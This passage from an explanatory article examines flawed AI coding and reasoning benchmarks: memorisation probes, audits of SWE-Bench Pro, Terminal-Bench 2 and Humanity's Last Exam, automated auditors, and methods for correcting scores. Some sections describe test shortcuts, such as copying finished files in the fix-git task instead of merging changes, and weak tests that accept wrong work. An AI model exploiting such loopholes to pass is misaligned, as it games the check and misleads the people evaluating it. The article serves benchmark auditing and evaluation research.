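Claude's example is weaker. After being told which astropy issue was meant, it quoted four lines of code and the comment above them. The fix deleted those lines, so a model trained on an older copy of astropy could have quoted them without seeing the fix.

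GPT-5.2's answer on another Django item differs from the gold patch, although OpenAI describes the two as identical. The gold patch makes Django skip a database query when a login attempt lacks a username or password. GPT-5.2 reproduced this condition word for word but put it in the wrong place, before the lines that look for a username supplied under another name. On a site whose code passes `email` instead of `username`, its patch would reject every login. GPT-5.2 had still memorized part of the fix, since the hint it received mentioned only the username and the condition also covers the password.

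The probe is good evidence of contamination in models from three companies, but it can't be used to correct any model's score because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's memory probe had found fewer and milder cases of memorization on that benchmark, and no model had produced a complete gold patch. By July, OpenAI had audited SWE-Bench Pro as well.

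The automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The agents and the researcher who reviewed their work judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settles on an estimate of about 30% and sorts the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
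- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.
- Misleading prompts point towards behaviour that the tests reject.

In one misleading prompt, the task is to write code that turns table-of-contents entries into text. The prompt specifies the format down to the spacing, and its examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

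The true share could be higher than either count, because neither the agents nor the engineers examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI also reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks. It must therefore have used a stricter rule to arrive at 249. A looser rule could have counted all 286, or 39% of the suite.

#### Broken tasks that models pass

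The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the same 731 tasks. If $b$ is the share of tasks that are broken and $s$ is the share passed, then the share that is both broken and passed is at least

$$b + s - 1.$$

With $b = 0.30$ and $s = 0.803$, this is about 0.10. Only 19.7% of the tasks failed, so even if every failed task was broken, another 10% of the benchmark must have been broken and still passed.

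| Who counted | Broken tasks | Failed tasks at 80.3% | Broken and passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 144 | 56 (7.7%) |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 219 | 144 | about 75 (10.3%) |
| Engineers | 249 | 144 | 105 (14.4%) |

These are minimums, since some of the 144 failures were probably on sound tasks that the model couldn't do.

Weak tests, the simplest explanation for the passes, are too rare to account for all of them. The engineers named low coverage as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. On their count, a model must have passed at least 36 tasks whose main flaw was something else, usually a flaw that should make passing harder. It may have remembered the fix, inferred the missing detail from the project's conventions or guessed correctly. Some of the engineers may also have been too strict. A "broken" task is not always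 impossible, so 70% isn't necessarily the highest score a model could get without cheating.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It suggests that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### What language models find

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do most of an audit by itself. Their tool, BenchGuard, puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings into one prompt and asks the model to find inconsistencies between them without running the task.

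BenchGuard's first audit covered ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped check. It found 12 defects, and the benchmark's developers confirmed them all. In two of the tasks, parts that look reasonable separately contradict each other. One task's instructions name one data file, but its reference solution reads another. The other requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but its grading script checks for ordinary drug names such as Foscarnet.

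The ScienceAgentBench results can't show how much BenchGuard misses, because BenchGuard's own audit produced the list of 12. BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test because experts had separately reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues broke those revisions down into 24 distinct issues.

| Auditor | Issues identified exactly | Including partial matches | Findings reported |
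|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 (54.2%) | 79.2% | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 87.5% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 of 24 (45.8%) | 95.8% | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | 58.3% | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 58.3% | 58 |
| Any of the five | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | 95.8% | 383 |

Using five models instead of one raises the share found from 54.2% to 83.3%, at a total cost of $14.38. But someone then has to sort through 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues went through the 272 that matched no expert revision. They judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies and grouped these into five clusters. The rest were mostly warnings about scoring, matters of scientific judgment and minor points of wording. The sorting took them less than an hour, but people who knew the tasks less well would probably need longer.

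The models' own confidence is of limited help in sorting the findings. BenchGuard labels a finding "Confirmed" if the model gives it at least a 0.8 probability of being real, even though nobody has confirmed it yet, and Tu and colleagues warn that these probabilities aren't calibrated.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. In their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 opens each task's files, applies the five-developer standard and cites a file for every problem it reports. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, taken from recent model announcements and from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The tool reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

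Coding and mathematics did better than most subjects, with major issues in 14.1% and 13.2% of tasks, compared with over 40% in medicine and in safety. Mathematics items usually have a single answer and no software to go wrong, and about two thirds of their major issues came from unclear instructions. The averages conceal large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Major issues | Only minor issues |
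|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4.2%) | 36 (7.2%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 (11.6%) | 142 (19.4%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 (5.6%) | 19 (21.3%) |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 225 | 77 (34.2%) | 56 (24.9%) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 60 | 0 | 3 (5.0%) |
| IneqMath | 300 | 21 (7.0%) | 24 (8.0%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5 (2.5%) | 9 (4.5%) |
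| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 137 (27.4%) | 69 (13.8%) |

The overall share of tasks with major issues, 25.7%, depends on which benchmarks the researchers included and how many tasks they took from each, so it isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general. Some of the findings are also wrong. When people checked 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If each flagged task depended on a single finding and 73% of findings were correct across all the benchmarks, the share would fall to about 19%.

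The auditor also misses flaws, especially in coding. It found major issues in only 21 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed tasks among the 138 they read. On SWE-Bench Pro, it found major or minor issues in 227 tasks, between OpenAI's counts of 200 and 249. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how serious a flaw must be to make a task broken. However, the two audits may not have picked the same tasks, even though their totals are similar.

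The figures in the table come from reading the task files alone. On several benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also let the auditor read agents' recorded attempts, and it generally found more issues. On average, only 53% of the major issues it found with the recordings had also counted as major when it read just the files. The files-only audit therefore missed or downgraded nearly half, though Wang and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that it is robust. The findings based on recorded attempts seem reliable, since reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 on SWE-bench Verified.

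Auditing 500 tasks from their files costs $200 to $400, or about $0.60 a task. This is cheap enough for a first screening, but the error rates are too high for it to replace the later stages.

### Three audits of Terminal-Bench 2

Terminal-Bench 2 is the best benchmark for comparing auditors, because three groups have separately looked for faults in it. Its developers had been unusually careful. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and an agent tried to find ways to cheat.

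The maintainers later proposed changes to 22 of the 89 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside four of these, where the changes concerned things like memory limits, and counted 21 issues in the other 18. Their auditor, which could read recorded attempts, identified 14 of the 21 exactly and another three partly. Its recall was therefore 66.7%, or 81.0% with partial matches. The precision of its 24 findings was 58.3%, or 70.8% with partial matches. (According to their own notes, the maintainers' changes didn't address one of the 14. Leaving it out gives a recall of 13 out of 20, or 65%.)

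The other findings could still be correct despite the low precision here, since the maintainers hadn't fixed everything. The auditor also reported flaws in 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings from seven of those tasks and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

Earlier, one researcher had carried out a simpler audit alone, giving Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asking it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It gave 14 tasks a 3 and one a 2. The researcher read these 15, confirmed ten, dismissed two as false alarms and left three unvetted for lack of expertise.

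A task called fix-git received the lowest rating. The agent has to find lost changes to a website in a part of the project's history that no branch points to, then merge them back. However, the agent can also read a folder that contains finished versions of the files. The tests check only the files' contents, so the agent could pass by copying the finished versions without merging anything. This is the same kind of shortcut as the corrected line pasted into the `median` complaint. The maintainers' changes later fixed the problem.

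In another task, regex-log, the agent writes a pattern that picks out certain IP addresses from a log. The reference solution accepts some numbers that start with a zero, such as 01, which the task's rules forbid. No test includes an address with such a number, so a solution with the same mistake passes.

Claude was plainly wrong about two tasks. In one about chess, it said the tests missed cases that they did cover. In the other, where the agent extracts moves from a video, it objected that the tests required only 90% accuracy, although the instructions state that threshold. The maintainers did change the video task because it depended on a YouTube link that could stop working, but Claude hadn't given that reason.

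Auto Benchmark Audit missed the flaw in fix-git and didn't list regex-log at all, even though it used a newer model. This is most likely because the auditors asked different questions. Under the five-developer standard, an auditor asks whether a competent person who follows the instructions would pass. That is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but asking how much the tests cover is better for finding tests that accept wrong work. An auditor should ask both questions, preferably in separate runs.

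### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Reasoning benchmarks have no hidden tests, so a wrong answer key does the most damage. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, rechecked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and outside experts to check 321 questions without images. Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

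The organizers made the problem worse by selecting questions that leading models got wrong, because a model that gives the right answer "fails" if the key is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key and models correctly answer 80% of the rest. If the organizers keep only the questions that models fail, they keep all of the 5% but only a fifth of the other 95%, or 19% of all submissions. Wrong keys then make up 5 out of every 24 questions kept, or 21%. The same effect applies to any benchmark that selects questions this way.

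The organizers found a lower error rate. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting every answer that at least one expert disputed raises the rate to 25%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting disagreement. Experts who disagree with an answer key can also be wrong, particularly on questions at the edge of current knowledge.

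*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Other experts then weighed the evidence. If a flaw seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose one or combined them. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not determine whether the other 689 were correct.

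Zhai and colleagues also looked for faults in the explanations, which don't affect the score, so the 1,143 revisions don't mean that 1,143 answers were wrong. The 689 unsettled questions may be the more important result, because they leave more than a quarter of the benchmark without a reliable key. Experts who know that several strong models agree on a different answer may give that answer too much credit, which could introduce the models' shared mistakes into the revised key.

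### What people and models overlook

People who know a subject well tend to overlook missing information because they fill it in themselves. In one BixBench task, the instructions ask for all significantly changed genes, but the reference program drops two samples without the instructions mentioning it. The experts who reviewed the task didn't point this out, but all five of BenchGuard's models flagged it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the omission seemed natural to people who understood the reason for it.

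Models have more trouble spotting flaws that only someone who knows a field's conventions would see. None of the five models noticed that "frequency ratio" was ambiguous in another BixBench question. Models may also be worse at judging what a test leaves out, since OpenAI's engineers reported low coverage in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro and its agents in only 4.1%. Experts can overcorrect, however. One BixBench revision required a decimal instead of a percentage, although the grader already accepted both.

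Two auditors who work separately can estimate how much both of them missed. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ real flaws and have $m$ of these in common, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The overlap between two audits can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. If the second auditor found two thirds of the flaws the first one found, it probably found two thirds of all flaws. In Terminal-Bench 2, the maintainers' changes gave 21 issues, and Auto Benchmark Audit found 14 of those plus at least eight others. This gives an estimated total of $21 \times 22 / 14$, or 33. Together they found 29, so about four would remain, and regex-log may be one of them. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that a flaw found by one auditor is no more likely to be found by the other, but some flaws are easier for any auditor to find.

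### Who has an interest in the result

Nearly every organisation that has audited these benchmarks has something to gain from the result. OpenAI sells models that are ranked on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a repost on a Chinese news portal, relays commenters' complaint that OpenAI rejected SWE-Bench Pro just after a rival model, Grok 4.5, had overtaken OpenAI's. The timing is a reason to check the audit, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong. The test that expects two spaces where the prompt shows one is faulty regardless of who reports it. OpenAI was also criticising its own judgment, because it had helped create SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

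The other auditors have interests as well. Several of BenchGuard's developers work at Phylo, which published the revised BixBench tasks they used as a standard, so that standard is less independent than it appears. The researcher who audited Terminal-Bench 2 working alone was a fellow at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for such audits. FutureHouse used its own agent to recheck HLE and then released a corrected subset. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on HLE, and Phan and colleagues were defending a benchmark they had built.

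Publishing the evidence for each item is a better safeguard than looking for an auditor with no stake in the results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests and checks for leaked answers. OpenAI's two posts give totals and a few worked examples, so a reader can dispute the examples but would need the verdict on each task to check the totals. Wang and colleagues released their findings for each task, along with the files those findings cite. They also published a finding that their own reviewer rejected, a complaint about which web addresses a grader should accept as sources.

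## Correcting a score and saying what it supports

After an audit identifies flawed items, the published scores still include them. The benchmark's developers can repair the items and run every system again, drop the items, publish a second score for only the sound items, or retire the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers proposed repairs, while OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Dropping items is the easiest choice because anyone with each system's item-by-item results can recalculate the scores without running a model, but it can also introduce new errors.

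### Two models on 100 items

Suppose a benchmark has 75 sound items, 10 weakly tested items whose tests accept wrong work, and 15 strict items whose tests reject correct work unless it includes a detail missing from the instructions. Model A correctly solves all 15 strict items but never includes the required detail. Model B solves only five of them, by reproducing fixes from its training data that include the required details. Both models submit wrong work for all 10 weakly tested items.

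| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items solved (of 75) | 50 | 48 |
| Weakly tested items passed with wrong work (of 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Strict items solved (of 15) | 15 | 5 |
| Strict items passed (of 15) | 0 | 5 |
| Published score | 60% | 63% |
| Score after repairing the 25 flawed items | 65% | 53% |
| Score after dropping all 25 | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Score after dropping only the 15 strict items | 70.6% | 68.2% |

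Model A has 10 false passes and 15 false failures, so its corrected score is 60 − 10 + 15, or 65. The published score is only five points too low because most of the errors cancel out, but 25 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. The published ranking is also wrong, because B leads by three points even though A solved 12 more items.

Dropping all 25 flawed items puts A ahead, but by less than three points, because it removes the strict items, on which A did much better than B. Repairing the items would keep that evidence.

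### Scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues, who built Auto Benchmark Audit, recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that their auditor had flagged after reading agents' recorded attempts. Average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. They also tried a narrower filter that removed only tasks with major flaws. The table shows some of the systems, each a model combined with agent software, with their ranks in brackets.

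| System | Original score | All flagged tasks removed | Only major flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
| Sonar, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1) | 90.8% (1) | 84.1% (1) |
| EPAM, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5) | 87.5% (13) | 81.3% (7) |
| Warp | 75.6% (11) | 88.3% (4) | 79.7% (15) |
| Sonar, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% (15) | 88.0% (7) | 80.0% (14) |
| **Terminal-Bench 2** | | | |
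| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 82.2% (1) | 90.8% (1) | 87.7% (1) |
| ForgeCode, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% (2) | 88.2% (5) | 84.9% (2) |
| Terminus-KIRA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (11) | 88.4% (4) | 83.2% (9) |

Removing any group of items raises a system's score if it passed fewer of them than of the rest. If $s$ is the original score, $f$ the share of items removed and $p$ the pass rate on those items, the score rises by

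$$\frac{f\,(s-p)}{1-f}.$$

The published percentages imply that the broader filter removed about 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. The top system had passed about a third of the removed tasks and 91% of the rest, which is why its score rose by more than 11 points.

The rise therefore shows that systems failed the flagged tasks more often than the others, but not why. Faulty tests would have this effect, but so would harder tasks. The auditor could also see which attempts had failed, so it may have searched harder for faults in those cases. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that agents had passed a good number of the flagged tasks. The auditor therefore didn't flag only failures, but it may still have flagged them more readily. A useful control would be to remove unflagged tasks with the same estimated repair times as the flagged ones and see whether scores rose less.

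The large changes in rank on SWE-bench Verified were mostly among systems with nearly equal original scores. The top three kept their places. The next 12 had scored between 74.8% and 77.4%, and after the broader filter they scored between 87.5% and 88.3%, a spread of about three tasks. Of the 66 pairs among these 12 systems, 27 kept their order, 20 reversed it and 19 were tied before or after filtering. Warp rose seven places under one filter and fell four under the other.

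Terminal-Bench 2 has a more serious reversal. ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA both ran Claude Opus 4.6, and ForgeCode led by 7.1 points, or about six of the 89 tasks. The lead disappeared once the flagged tasks were removed. The leaderboard can't show whether ForgeCode is better at working out what an unclear task requires or its developers tuned it to this benchmark's quirks.

### Auditing only the failures

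A company that finds its model scoring below expectations will naturally examine the items that the model failed. Dropping the ones an auditor judges flawed can only raise that model's score, even if the auditor is wrong about every item. Suppose two models each pass 80 of 100 items, with no failures in common. An auditor examines the first model's 20 failures and drops 10 of them. The first model now scores 80 out of 90 (88.9%) and the second 70 out of 90 (77.8%), although neither model has changed.

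This kind of audit also leaves every false pass in place. In the example of 100 items, dropping only the strict items gives Model A 70.6%, further from its true 65% than the published score. Dropping the 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would not give a fair corrected score either, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 tended to fail.

A better method is to check random samples of both passes and failures. If $a$ is the share of checked passes that are false and $b$ the share of checked failures that are false, the corrected score is

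$$s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b.$$

For Model A, this is $0.60 \times 50/60 + 0.40 \times 15/40$, or 65%. On a 500-item benchmark with the same error rates, checking 50 passes and 50 failures would give a standard error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to reveal a badly inflated score, but not to rank models with similar scores.

A developer could improve its own score by selectively excluding flagged tasks, so Wang and colleagues apply fixed exclusion rules to every system and choose not to offer a "cleaned" leaderboard. Warp's two opposite moves suggest that choosing the rule before seeing how it affects the scores would be a further safeguard.

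### Looking for mixed skills with item statistics

All of these corrections require someone to find the flaws. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, instead uses the pattern of which test takers pass which items. *Fluid Benchmarking*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), explains that the method usually estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination. An item is difficult if few test takers get it right, and it discriminates well if strong test takers do much better on it than weak ones.

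If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the results of 114 models to look for wrong keys among 20,986 multiple-choice items. The reference labels used to check the method were rough, so an expert would still need to confirm each suspected error.

However, estimating a single ability for each model doesn't correct a ranking. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version of the method, which models only ability and question difficulty. On one dataset, the estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.99 with the average scores and ranked the models in the same order. A false pass raises a model's estimated ability as well as its average score.

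An item may also depend on several abilities. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the formula for this case:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } j) = \sigma(a_j^\top \theta_m + d_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ lists the model's abilities, $a_j$ lists weights for how much the item depends on each, and $d_j$ is higher for easier items. The probability of passing is found by multiplying each ability by its weight, adding the results and $d_j$, and using $\sigma$ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1. If an item has a weight of 1 for both reading and coding and $d_j = -1$, a model with 2 in reading and 0 in coding has a 73% chance of passing, and so does one with 0 in reading and 2 in coding. This item can't distinguish the two models, but their results over many items with different weights can.

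In September 2026, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* applied this approach to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety. Without information about which was which, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. It also found that some benchmarks mix the two:

| Benchmark | Intended to test | What BenchMIRT found |
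|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | Results depended much more on reasoning than on safety |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge, where refusing or not knowing is the desired result | Models with stronger reasoning scored lower |
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | Most requests tracked safety, but those for copyrighted text did so much less |
| WildJailbreak | Resistance to harmful prompts, without refusing harmless ones | Harmful prompts tracked safety and harmless ones tracked reasoning |

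One BBQ question involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can fail it by confusing the two people, even if it has no stereotype about age. Ai2 points out that measuring more than one thing doesn't necessarily make a benchmark flawed, but it does make a single score hard to interpret. An auditor could check a coding benchmark for this too, for example by testing whether SWE-bench items with a suggested fix depend on different abilities from those without one.

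### Why a shared pattern doesn't identify a skill

The calculation produces unnamed dimensions, which researchers then name. The direction of each dimension is also arbitrary, so in one of Ai2's plots a lower number on the safety dimension means a safer model. The number of dimensions depends on the benchmarks used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Ai2 got the same two dimensions each time it repeated its analysis, which shows that the result is stable but not that "safety" is one ability.

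Scores can rise together for reasons other than a shared skill. Children with larger shoes read better because they are older, so a statistical analysis of shoe sizes and reading scores would find a strong common factor that reflects age. For language models, the obvious equivalent of age is model size.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, examined this problem. To show that several benchmarks measure mathematical skill, their scores should rise together (convergent validity), and they should be more closely related to one another than to scores on, say, history trivia (discriminant validity). The usual test is a factor model,

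$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ is a model's list of benchmark scores, $f$ its hidden abilities, $L$ the strength of each ability's effect on each score, and $e$ the error. Kearns fitted such a model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. One factor dominated the results, and Kearns concludes that it was probably a stand-in for model size. In an earlier study of 591 models from the same leaderboard, other researchers had found a similar dominant factor and named it "Artificial General Ability".

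Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, explicitly includes model size. It assumes that size affects abilities and that abilities affect scores, with some error. This removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. But developers of commercial models often keep model sizes secret, which makes the method hard to apply to the best systems. Size is also only one possible reason that scores rise together. Scores on a group of benchmarks would also rise together if some developers trained on the whole group and others didn't.

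Items can also stay linked even after the analysis accounts for ability, as they would if a dozen coding problems used the same faulty program. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found such links in results from more than 4,000 models. Treating linked items as independent makes a score look more precise than it is.

Item statistics therefore help a researcher choose which items to read next. But to decide whether a factor reflects diagnosis, memory or model size, the researcher has to change one of these and see what happens, for instance by comparing models of the same size or deleting the suggested fixes.

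### Publishing the evidence with the score

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail, which would include the remaining uncertainty and a second score for any cleaner subset. For Model A, this would mean publishing a score of 60% on all 100 items and 66.7% on the 75 sound ones, with a list of the other 25 and the evidence against each. Readers could then check the list or make their own.

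Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them, and included no results for other companies' models.

This conflicts with another popular remedy, writing new tasks and keeping them private, as Cognition does with FrontierCode. Private tasks protect against contamination, but outsiders can't check them for broken tests or give-away wording. Letting an independent auditor inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement would reduce the conflict, as would releasing each version's tasks once a new version replaces it.

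A repaired benchmark needs a new version number, because a score of 80% before the repair may not be equivalent to 80% after it. Running several older systems on both versions shows how much of a change in scores comes from the benchmark. Cognition's comparison of eight models on two versions of FrontierCode helps show this, though the second version introduced new tasks as well as new criteria.

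### Should some tasks stay underspecified?

Repairing an unclear task usually means adding the missing requirements to its instructions. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, the blogger jonathanpgabor thinks this can remove a skill worth testing. The blogger asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The result passed some simple tests, but it let users commit and modify files outside the project's folder, a serious fault that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

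A hidden test for the fault seems unfair unless the instructions state the rule, but then an agent only has to follow a list, whereas a working developer has to think of such dangers unprompted. The blogger says this may partly explain why benchmark scores improve faster than agents' usefulness. GPT-5.2-codex did better overall but still made the same mistake in 75% of a small number of runs.

A reader of the post objected that a sensible developer might leave this protection out of a first version, and that agents would probably include it if told the code was for a large commercial product.

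The blogger's argument justifies hidden requirements that a competent developer would infer, but not ones like the function name `get_annotation` in the pylint item, which even a highly skilled solver couldn't infer. To tell the two kinds apart, a benchmark's creators could show only the instructions to a real panel of five developers, like the imaginary one Wang and colleagues describe. If all five protect files outside the folder, the hidden test is fair. If only two do, the reader's objection is right and the requirement belongs in the instructions.

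Choosing a leaderboard filter raises the same question. The flaws that Wang and colleagues call minor are gaps that a developer could fill with some effort, so removing the tasks that contain them leaves fewer tests of that effort. Someone choosing an agent for vaguely worded requests has a reason to prefer the score that includes those tasks.

### Rankings and absolute scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks helped the field despite these faults. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test data away, but researchers put it online and competed on it for years, which should have made the results worthless.

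Hardt explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings carry over to new data much better than absolute scores do. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in pictures. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 study in which researchers collected new test images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the systems hardly changed. Researchers later built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, from noisy web data and trained the main ImageNet-era systems on it from scratch. The systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

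Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language models. Researchers trained the older systems on the same data, but each language model has its own training data, so a worse model can rank higher if its data more closely resembles the test. Many current rankings also combine results from different tasks, and in popular benchmarks of this kind, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

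The corrected leaderboards partly support Hardt's distinction. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the flagged tasks raised the leading scores by 11 to 13 points but left the top three in the same order, so their ranking held up better than their scores. But the order of the next 12 matched the original little better than chance, and on Terminal-Bench 2 a seven-point lead disappeared. Rankings can change even more when the grader adds a requirement. On IneqMath, o3 went from last to first of five models once the reasoning counted too. A ranking is most trustworthy when the gaps between scores are large and the new test requires the same skill as the old one.

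To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before testing it. This would help if one model had more practice with the format. It wouldn't help Model A, because each hidden detail in the strict items is specific to one item, and B would still remember the five it had seen. Training could also teach every model the benchmark's shortcuts, as it did with VSI-Bench. And outsiders can't always retrain a commercial model.

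Koyejo compares the two uses of a benchmark to a compass and a certificate. A development team can use a rough ranking to see whether a change helped, and if the ranking is misleading, the team usually loses only some time. Someone deciding whether a system is ready for use needs the absolute score to be meaningful, and a mistake may harm people who had no part in the decision. A company can run a trial before relying on the system, but a regulator often has to act on public evidence or wait until after release.

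Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team so that the model can sort incoming bugs. A sound ranking could help the director decide which models to try first, but the director would have to test them on the company's own bug reports to find out whether any can do the job.
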